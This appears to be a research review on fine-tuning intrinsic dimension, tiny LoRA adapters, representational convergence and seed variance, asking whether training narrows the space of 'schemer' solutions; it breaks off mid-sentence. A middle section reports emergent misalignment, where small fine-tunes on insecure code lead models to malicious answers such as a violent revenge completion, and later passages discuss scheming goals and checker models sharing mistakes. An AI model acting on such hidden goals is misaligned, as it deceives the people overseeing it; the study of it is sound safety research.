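Developers often fine-tune a model with billions of parameters on a few thousand examples, so the task can't need most of those parameters. To find out how many it does need, one can freeze the model and look for the fewest numbers that training must adjust to learn the task. That minimum is the task's intrinsic dimension. It seems to fall as pretrained language models grow, which at first suggests that scale narrows the range of solutions.

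### How to measure it

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*:

1. Take a network with D parameters and freeze their starting values.
2. Choose d random directions in the D-dimensional space of parameter settings, and freeze those too.
3. Train only d numbers, one per direction, which control how far the parameters move along it.
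4. Raise d until the network reaches 90% of the performance that ordinary training gives.

Each trained number changes all the parameters at once, in fixed proportions. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of ordinary training's performance because the d needed to match it exactly varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy.

Their illustration is a problem with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100. The first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which a solution can move and still be a solution, and ten random directions are just enough to reach one. In their account, the general rule is:

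dimensions of the solution set = D − d

For a network of 199,210 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, d was about 750. Li and colleagues then tried 20 networks of different widths and depths. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but d varied only by a factor of 1.33, and much of that may have been noise. They concluded that each extra parameter added one dimension to the solution set. The task affected d far more than the size of the network did. When a network had to memorize 50,000 random labels, d rose to 190,000.

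### The fall with size in pretrained models

Those networks started from random parameters, whereas Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, started from pretrained language models. Their tasks included MRPC, in which a model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP has 363,000. They used the original method and a "structure-aware" version, which uses one of the d numbers per layer to control how much that layer changes.

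| Model | MRPC, original method | MRPC, structure-aware | QQP, structure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 |

With the structure-aware method, the larger model needed fewer numbers in every pair. The original method gave the opposite result for BERT on MRPC, so the trend depends somewhat on the method.

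Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same general trend when they added other model families, including BART, Electra, Albert, XLNet, T5 and XLM-R. These families differ in pretraining method as well as size, and the method made a large difference among models of about 100 million parameters. Pretraining one family in the same way at many sizes would have been a cleaner experiment, but it was too expensive for them.

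All the values are upper bounds, since better directions might reach 90% of the ordinary fine-tuning score with fewer numbers. The 90% standard is also lenient, because if ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% right, the threshold is only 76.5%, on a task where always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%.

Pretraining lowers the intrinsic dimension even when model size stays fixed. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension kept falling throughout pretraining, although none of the tasks was part of it. Larger models may therefore have a lower intrinsic dimension partly because they learn more from their pretraining text, which leaves less for fine-tuning to add.

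*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applies the measure to reasoning, but warns that it may reflect artifacts of particular model families or datasets.

### Adapters with a handful of parameters

More recent evidence comes mostly from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune large models. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W frozen and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter:

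new matrix = W + γBA

B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192 trainable numbers.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning when Llama-3.1-8B learned mathematics from rewards. The article's explanation is that rewards carry little information. If each attempt at a problem supplies one bit, right or wrong, then 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the whole model has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that. When models learned by copying written examples instead, every token carried information, and small adapters fell behind full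 fine-tuning once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that three million trained parameters are far more than necessary. Its method, TinyLoRA, adds a mixture of a few fixed random changes to each weight matrix and trains only the proportions, which every layer can share. Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training on written solutions instead reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

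The larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of full fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for two of them.

| Model | Before training | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 55.2 |

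Training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 66% of the full improvement, while training 16 gave the 3-billion-parameter model about 29%. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion parameters might learn many tasks when only a handful are trained. They also suspect the models already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change their style, for instance by writing longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems.

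*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten models, and its results make the size trend harder to interpret. With 16 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.8 percentage points on GSM8K, rising from 64.9% to about 80%. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4.8 points, although it started at 22.6% and had more room to improve. In this test, the models picked each token at random, in proportion to its predicted probability. When the 7B model always picked the most probable token instead, it scored 88.0% before training and gained only 0.7 points. Most of its improvement in the first test must therefore have come from more consistently choosing answers it already favored, which could plausibly take very few parameters. But a version of the model specialized in mathematics gained 14.2 points when picking the most probable token, so this explanation can't account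 for every result.

Tiny adapters also work outside mathematics. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used them for programming, general knowledge and database queries as well, and kept 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA. They first trained a model with an ordinary adapter, then trained the tiny adapter to imitate it. On mathematics, this earned about 10% more reward than training the tiny adapter directly on reward. A very short description of the good behavior may therefore exist even when training with so few parameters can't easily find it.

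Too much freedom can also do harm. *Structure Over Scale* reports that in reinforcement learning, raising adapter rank past some threshold can make performance collapse permanently.

TinyLoRA doesn't measure intrinsic dimension as Li and colleagues defined it, because it works within the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices instead of random directions in the whole parameter space. Still, it supports the older finding that larger models need fewer adjustments, at least for Qwen2.5 models learning mathematics. Evidence on the effect of model size is limited for other model families and tasks.

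### A larger solution set with a shorter description

It would be easy to conclude that larger models have fewer solutions to choose from. By Li and colleagues' formula, they have more. RoBERTa-Base has about 125 million parameters and RoBERTa-Large about 355 million, so for MRPC:

RoBERTa-Base: 125,000,000 − 896 = 124,999,104 dimensions

RoBERTa-Large: 355,000,000 − 207 = 354,999,793 dimensions

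The larger model's solution set has about 230 million more dimensions. Only 689 of them come from the fall in d, and the rest come from the added parameters. If d had risen from 896 to a million, the solution set would still have gained about 229 million dimensions.

The task takes fewer bits to describe with the larger model. At 32 bits per number, the change that fine-tuning makes takes 28,672 bits to write down for RoBERTa-Base and 6,624 for RoBERTa-Large, plus the seed that generated the random directions. The larger model's solution is simpler in this sense, which helps with guarantees about error on new data. But the description is short only for someone who already has the pretrained model, and RoBERTa-Large takes almost three times as many bits to store as RoBERTa-Base.

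Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the solution set. For a flat set that extends forever, like the one in the problem with ten sums, this gives D minus the set's dimension, which matches the formula. For any set of limited extent it gives D, because a plane of lower dimension can always miss the set. Parameters in real models can't grow without limit, so the strict definition would be useless in practice. Araya and colleagues suggest requiring only a high probability of meeting the set, or thickening the set slightly, and they point out that the 90% threshold already does something similar.

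With a 90% threshold, D − d no longer gives the dimension of the solution set. If a network is comfortably above 90%, any small enough change to its parameters leaves it above 90%, so the set of such networks has all D dimensions. The value of d depends instead on how wide this set is and how far from it training starts.

Suppose that D is 1,000 and the solutions fill a ball of radius 6, whose center lies at distance R from the starting point. A random set of d directions through the starting point typically comes within R × √(1 − d/D) of the center, so reaching the ball takes roughly:

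d = D × (1 − 6²/R²)

This gives d = 640 if training starts at distance 10, but only 360 if it starts at distance 7.5. The solution set is the same ball in both cases, with the same volume and 1,000 dimensions, so d falls only because training starts closer to it.

This fits what *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* found about real networks. The chance of success jumped from 0 to 1 as d passed a threshold. That threshold was lower when training started from a lower error and higher when the target was stricter. The fall in d during RoBERTa's pretraining could likewise mean the model was moving closer to good solutions for all six tasks. Larger pretrained models may need fewer numbers for the same reason, even if good solutions take up no more of their parameter space. Li and colleagues caution that they estimated the solution set's dimension, not its volume.

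The number of dimensions also doesn't measure how many different functions the solution set contains, because the formula counts both directions that never change an output and directions that change behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

A low d describes only part of the solution set. Araya and colleagues prove that if the set consists of several flat pieces, d depends only on the piece with the most dimensions. Adding any number of lower-dimensional pieces leaves d unchanged, however the models in them behave, so the share of schemers can't be inferred from d.

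It is also unclear how well these results describe ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown that SGD stays in such a low-dimensional space when it isn't constrained to. Even if 207 numbers can describe one solution, ordinary fine-tuning may reach a different one.

### Small changes that cause broad misalignment

If adjusting a few numbers is enough to teach a model useful behavior, it may also be enough to teach harmful behavior. In emergent misalignment, some models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begin to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced this broad misalignment with a rank-1 adapter.

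In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code to study how the effect on alignment varies with size. They used rank-32 adapters for the open models. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model on secure code, and had both copies complete 240 neutral sentence openings. For an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the copy trained on insecure code scored, averaged over two seeds.

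| Model | Parameters | Drop in alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −0.97 |

GPT-4o, whose size Schreiber and Goldstein put at 200 billion parameters based on an outside estimate, dropped by 2.38, while the smallest models hardly changed. Overall, the correlation between size and the drop was 0.67, and it rose to 0.90 when the experimenters fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead.

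This is suggestive, but the correlation for code depends on the few models above 200 billion parameters. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones were, if anything, less misaligned, though that could have been chance. A rank-32 adapter also has more parameters in a larger model, so the experiment doesn't test whether larger models need smaller adapters to become misaligned.

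On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before their broader alignment got measurably worse. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 steps and was still about as well aligned as its comparison copy. More training improved its performance on the task slightly but made its broader alignment much worse. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared early, and stopping training in time to avoid it meant losing much of what the model had learned of the task.

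Training may favor the broad solution because it is easier to learn, as Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They treat emergent misalignment as a case study in inductive bias. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to steer training toward other solutions by varying the learning schedule, but no strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. The narrow solutions that Schreiber and Goldstein found by stopping training early may be ones a model passes through on its way to a lower error.

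The adapters themselves might contribute to broad misalignment. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organization FAR.AI, proposes that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to teach a model a specific skill, so it pushes the model toward a broad change of personality that produces the same answers. If so, restricting the degrees of freedom would make training less safe, because the changes that take the fewest numbers to describe could be the ones that affect behavior everywhere.

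All these experiments trained models on bad behavior, whereas a schemer would have to arise from training that rewards good behavior. But they do suggest that a small update can make a large pretrained model badly misaligned, so the small size of a fine-tuning update doesn't guarantee that the model's motives have stayed the same.

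## Do separately trained large models arrive at the same representations?

When the solution set is larger, training can end at more parameter settings, but separate runs might still produce much the same model. Researchers have checked for this by comparing how the models represent their inputs. If large models tend to share their representations, training reaches a narrower range of solutions than the number of parameter settings would suggest.

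### Different parameters, same solution

Comparing the models' parameters directly doesn't work. Suppose a small network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network computes 2 times the first output plus 3 times the second, so its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are (2, 3).

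Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights of (−1, 1) and outgoing weights of (3, 2). Every parameter has changed, but the network produces the same output as before for every x. Averaging the original and swapped weights would give incoming weights of zero, so the network would output 0 for every x.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function a network computes. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, so a layer of 10 neurons has about 3.6 million settings that compute the same function. Other changes can also leave the function unchanged. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, call two models gauge equivalent if one transforms the other's last representation and its output layer undoes the transformation. For example, one model might double every value in the representation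 and halve the output weights.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites evidence that networks with the same architecture but different starting values often reach the same region of parameter space once their neurons are reordered to match. Much of the solution set therefore consists of copies that differ only in the order of their neurons. Reordering a schemer's neurons produces a schemer that behaves identically, so these permutations multiply schemers and non-schemers by about the same factor.

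### Two ways to compare representations

To get around this symmetry, researchers ignore individual neurons and ask which inputs each model treats as similar.

For each input, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is the share of the k closest inputs in one model that are also among the k closest in the other. The score is the average over all inputs. If the two nearest neighbors of "dog" are "wolf" and "cat" in one model and "wolf" and "fox" in another, the overlap for "dog" is 1/2.

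Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), uses all the similarities at once. For each model, one makes a table of how similar every pair of inputs is and adjusts it so that every row and column averages zero. With K₁ and K₂ as the two tables, and sums over all their entries:

CKA = sum of (K₁ × K₂) / √(sum of K₁² × sum of K₂²)

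A score of 1 means that the tables are the same apart from scale. Reordering a model's neurons doesn't change the score.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that two models each place six words on a line:

| | cat | dog | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second model | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the overlap for k = 1 is 1. But the first model puts vehicles closer to animals than fruit, and the second does the opposite. On a line, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is only about 0.25 here.

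### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a single statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only from shadows on a wall. Pictures and text play the part of the shadows. They suggest three causes:

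1. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks and more data leaves fewer options.
2. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it or come close.
3. Networks are biased toward simple solutions, and the bias gets stronger as they grow.

Only the first cause makes the solution set smaller, and it comes from the training data rather than the size of the network. Huh and colleagues grant that larger models can fit the same data in more ways, so they rely on simplicity bias to select among them. Their main experiments measure how similar models are but don't measure simplicity, which leaves this step largely untested.

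They also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealized world. The learners in the proof see pairs of observations and learn to tell pairs that occurred close together from random pairs. Such a learner does best when its similarities follow a formula:

similarity of a and b = ln(P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))) + constant

If two events occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is ln 8, or about 2.1, plus the constant. How often the events coincide doesn't depend on whether a learner sees pictures of them or reads about them, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities. The proof assumes that every observation captures everything about the event, which real observations don't. For example, Huh and colleagues note that a picture can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech.

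"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. It then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models about which items were neighbors. The highest overlap was only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbors out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The paper leaves open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

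### Does the convergence survive closer measurement?

Unrelated representations can get a high CKA score. For a fixed number of inputs, the score expected by chance rises with layer width. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when the models have more layers.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and found the score τ that chance rarely exceeds. They then calibrated the real score s:

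calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the overall layout, like the two models that placed six words on a line.

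*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation that treats a representation as a sum of a few attributes plus some error. Inputs that share many attributes end up close together in any accurate model, but models give the attributes different weights, so the overall layout can differ. The error should shrink with more data, and consistent with this, models agreed more about common words than about rare ones.

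*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that neighbor overlap also has a problem, because it can depend on the size of the collection. In a small collection, two models may match a picture of a car to the same neighbor because nothing else is close. In a large one, a vision model may match it to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same model of car.

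When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine structure. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not follow the earlier trend, in which models that scored higher on reasoning tests agreed more with a vision model.

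Models that handled the same kind of data agreed much more, with an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. In another test, on captions for pictures in the same category, six language models ranked the distances between captions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These comparisons bear more directly on how far training narrows the range of language models. The models may agree partly because their training text overlaps.

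Some of the similarity may come from architecture instead of training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612 with each other, while versions with random parameters scored 0.864. Neighbor overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435. They conclude that models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

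A few very large activations may explain part of this result. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared two small language models in their middle layers. CKA was about 0.81 with random parameters and about 0.01 after training, while neighbor overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Trained models can have a few activations far larger than the rest, which may dominate CKA but have less effect on the order of distances. This explanation doesn't account for the higher neighbor overlap that Usama and Chang found in untrained models, and the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

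In October 2026, Shi and colleagues tried to reconcile the competing results. They point out that some of the measures are stricter than others. Models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbors, but the reverse is not true. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same models even if neither made an error.

Shi and colleagues also found that calibration alone can remove a trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance score, and in some model families that score rises with size at least as fast as the real one. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the size trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, on a scale where 1 means similarity always rises with size and −1 means it always falls. In the Pythia family, the trend barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four families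 they tested, so they consider global convergence an open question.

The size trends are fragile in other ways too. In the BLOOMZ family, rescaling the features differently reversed both trends, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbor overlap. The LLaMA-1 results cover only three model sizes, too few to rule out chance.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses a third measure, which builds a tree for each model that links all the inputs with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. This measure mostly repeats neighbor overlap, because each tree always links every input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. Growing agreement between the trees therefore may not show that global structure is converging.

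The study's most relevant result for separate training runs comes from Pythia-410M, a small language model that its developers trained from several seeds. Each doubling of the test collection reduced neighbor overlap by about a third for pairs of a vision model and a language model, about 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for Pythia models that differed only in seed. The Pythia runs apparently share fine structure as well as broad categories. The experiment used only one size of Pythia model, so it can't show whether that agreement increases with scale.

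### The effect of width

Most of these studies compare models that differ in data and training as well as size, but experiments with image classifiers have isolated width, the number of neurons per layer. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting values. They measured similarity by looking for combinations of neurons in one network that varied together with combinations in another. Wider networks had more similar representations. Groups with more similar representations also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between representations.

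Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained on true labels reached more similar solutions than networks that memorized random labels. In their later layers, the memorizing networks differed from each other as much as they differed from the networks trained on true labels, even though they had all learned the same random labels almost perfectly.

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that on a simple image task, wide networks of different widths made the same individual predictions throughout training and had similar internal structure. But on ImageNet and in language modeling, differences between widths grew during training. Part of the difference came from random starting values, which add variance to the outputs in inverse proportion to width. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removes that randomness, but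 the average still did worse than one wide network, so narrow networks must also differ from wide ones in some systematic way.

Very large networks can become less alike in some of their layers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare the layers of image classifiers of increasing width and depth. The largest networks developed a "block structure", a long series of layers with nearly identical representations. This block was unique to each trained network, and its size and position varied with the seed. Outside the block, networks of different widths and depths often had similar representations.

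The block appeared in networks whose capacity was large relative to the training set. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the training set, the block appeared in narrower networks too. Within the block, one direction accounted for most of the variation between inputs, and the layers mostly passed it along. Deleting some of these layers hardly affected accuracy.

Networks therefore differed most in layers that were partly dispensable, as one would expect if training leaves spare capacity unconstrained. But when one direction dominates a representation, CKA mostly measures whether that direction matches, so the blocks might still have been similar in other respects. It is also unclear whether large language models develop such blocks during pretraining, which uses more tokens than the models have parameters. If a large model contained an unconstrained component, a similarity score that mainly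 reflected its other layers could easily miss it.

### Do shared representations constrain goals?

Two models could represent the world identically and still have different goals. In Carlsmith's example, the robot that wants to reach location B has to represent both locations, the routes to them and the fact that it is in training. A robot that goes to A because it wants reward needs much the same information. The Platonic hypothesis is about models of reality, and a better model of reality is useful to both schemers and non-schemers.

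Kirichenko and colleagues provide a small-scale example. They repaired bird classifiers that relied on a shortcut by retraining only the last layer, which shows that the same features could support both the shortcut and something closer to the intended solution.

Usama and Chang found a similar separation in language models. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could use the activations to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that models process a problem in similar ways but produce their answers differently. Later layers also prepare tokens from each model's own vocabulary, so some of the difference may be unrelated to reasoning.

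They also tested whether models use the information they share. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct could do so for another model with 66% accuracy, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% of a model's answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. Most of this shared information apparently had little influence on the models' answers.

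Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to transfer information between models by translating one model's internal state into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated state matched the right question out of 20 in 45% to 50% of cases. Inserting it while the second model was writing had the intended effect on the output in only one pair. For that pair, the output matched the right question in 23.3% of trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question.

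Some tasks may force models to work in similar ways. In mathematics, Usama and Chang found more similar representations on problems that most models solved (0.89) than on those most models failed (0.76). In the other three subjects, representations were more similar on the problems most models failed, though the difference for common sense was negligible. Usama and Chang suggest, but did not test, that arithmetic has few correct methods while other problems have many. If they are right, models should converge least where many different approaches earn a good score. According to the counting argument, many different goals earn a good score. If so, models could share most of their knowledge and still have different goals, unless an inductive bias led them all to the same one.

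### Models that make the same mistakes

Models that answer correctly necessarily agree, so agreement on wrong answers is more informative. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmark results, 71 on another and 20 on résumé ratings. Models often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

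*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, strengthened the trend. This is a problem for developers who use one model to check another, because the checker may miss mistakes it would have made itself.

Convergence on one representation could produce this pattern, but so could overlapping training data. The questions may also contribute, because an accurate model gets few easy questions wrong, and its remaining mistakes may come mostly from questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Usama and Chang found that pairs of models had more similar representations when both were wrong (0.959) than when both were right (0.897), so similar representations are not evidence that the models are right.

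Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of consulting several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

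## Does behavior vary less from run to run as models grow?

Researchers measure the effect of randomness in training by repeating the same run with different seeds and comparing the resulting models. Comparing models from different developers would not isolate this effect, because those models also differ in data and architecture. Whether larger models vary less depends on what researchers compare: average scores, individual answers, or behavior on out-of-distribution inputs.

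### Same score, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on MultiNLI, the test of how one sentence relates to another. The runs all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

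The models differed far more on sentences where a common shortcut fails: assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training could reach many equally attractive solutions, and that BERT's inductive biases were too weak to favor one.

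*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 models. The models that relied on word overlap and those that used sentence structure lay in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. Runs that differed in this behavior had therefore also reached different parts of the solution set.

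D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same kind of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging and other fields. They distinguish it from cases where the training data favor the wrong feature. In those cases every run should show the same defect, so repeating a run can't reveal it. For example, all four of Shah and colleagues' classifiers learned to read the digit and ignore the vehicle.

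D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 50 seeds and fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy on several tests, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets, both in percentage points. One of the tests, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
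| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its accuracy varied much less from run to run only on pixelated pictures. Its individual answers did differ less, with two BiT models disagreeing on 25.3% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 50.9% for two ResNet-50 models. This is a poor test of size, however, because BiT was also trained on far more pictures, and all 30 of its runs started from one pretrained model, which hides any variation pretraining would have added.

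### Individual answers

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, made a cleaner comparison. They pretrained BERT at five sizes, from 4 layers to 24, using 10 seeds at each size, and fine-tuned every pretrained model five times. For each test example, they split the average error over the 50 models of one size into three parts:

error = bias² + pretraining variance + fine-tuning variance

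Bias is the share of models that get the example wrong. Suppose the pretraining seed makes no difference and each fine-tuned model has a 10% chance of an error. Then bias² is 0.01 and the fine-tuning variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which add up to the error rate of 0.1. The table shows the averages for MultiNLI, and how often two models from the same pretraining run but with different fine-tuning seeds gave different answers.

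| Model | Bias² | Pretraining variance | Fine-tuning variance | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 7.2% |
| Small | 0.179 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 7.2% |
| Medium | 0.157 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 8.0% |
| Base | 0.134 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 8.5% |
| Large | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 8.6% |

Pretraining variance fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, while fine-tuning variance rose by about a fifth. Their sum hardly changed, from 0.053 to 0.050. Total error fell much further, from 0.256 to 0.161, so variance between runs rose from about 21% of total error to about 31%.

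Fine-tuning variance also generally rose with model size on the other tasks Zhong and colleagues tried. Pretraining variance fell less consistently. BERT-Large always had less than BERT-Base, but the order of the smaller models changed from task to task. Some fall is unavoidable as models become more accurate, because a model that always gives the right answer can't vary. Zhong and colleagues allowed for this by comparing examples on which the models had equal bias, and on MultiNLI the larger models still had lower pretraining variance.

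Fehlauer and colleagues watched the variation develop during pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds at each size. For each next token, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' predictions:

divergence = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to the same token. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Identical predictions give 0. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text, and found four phases:

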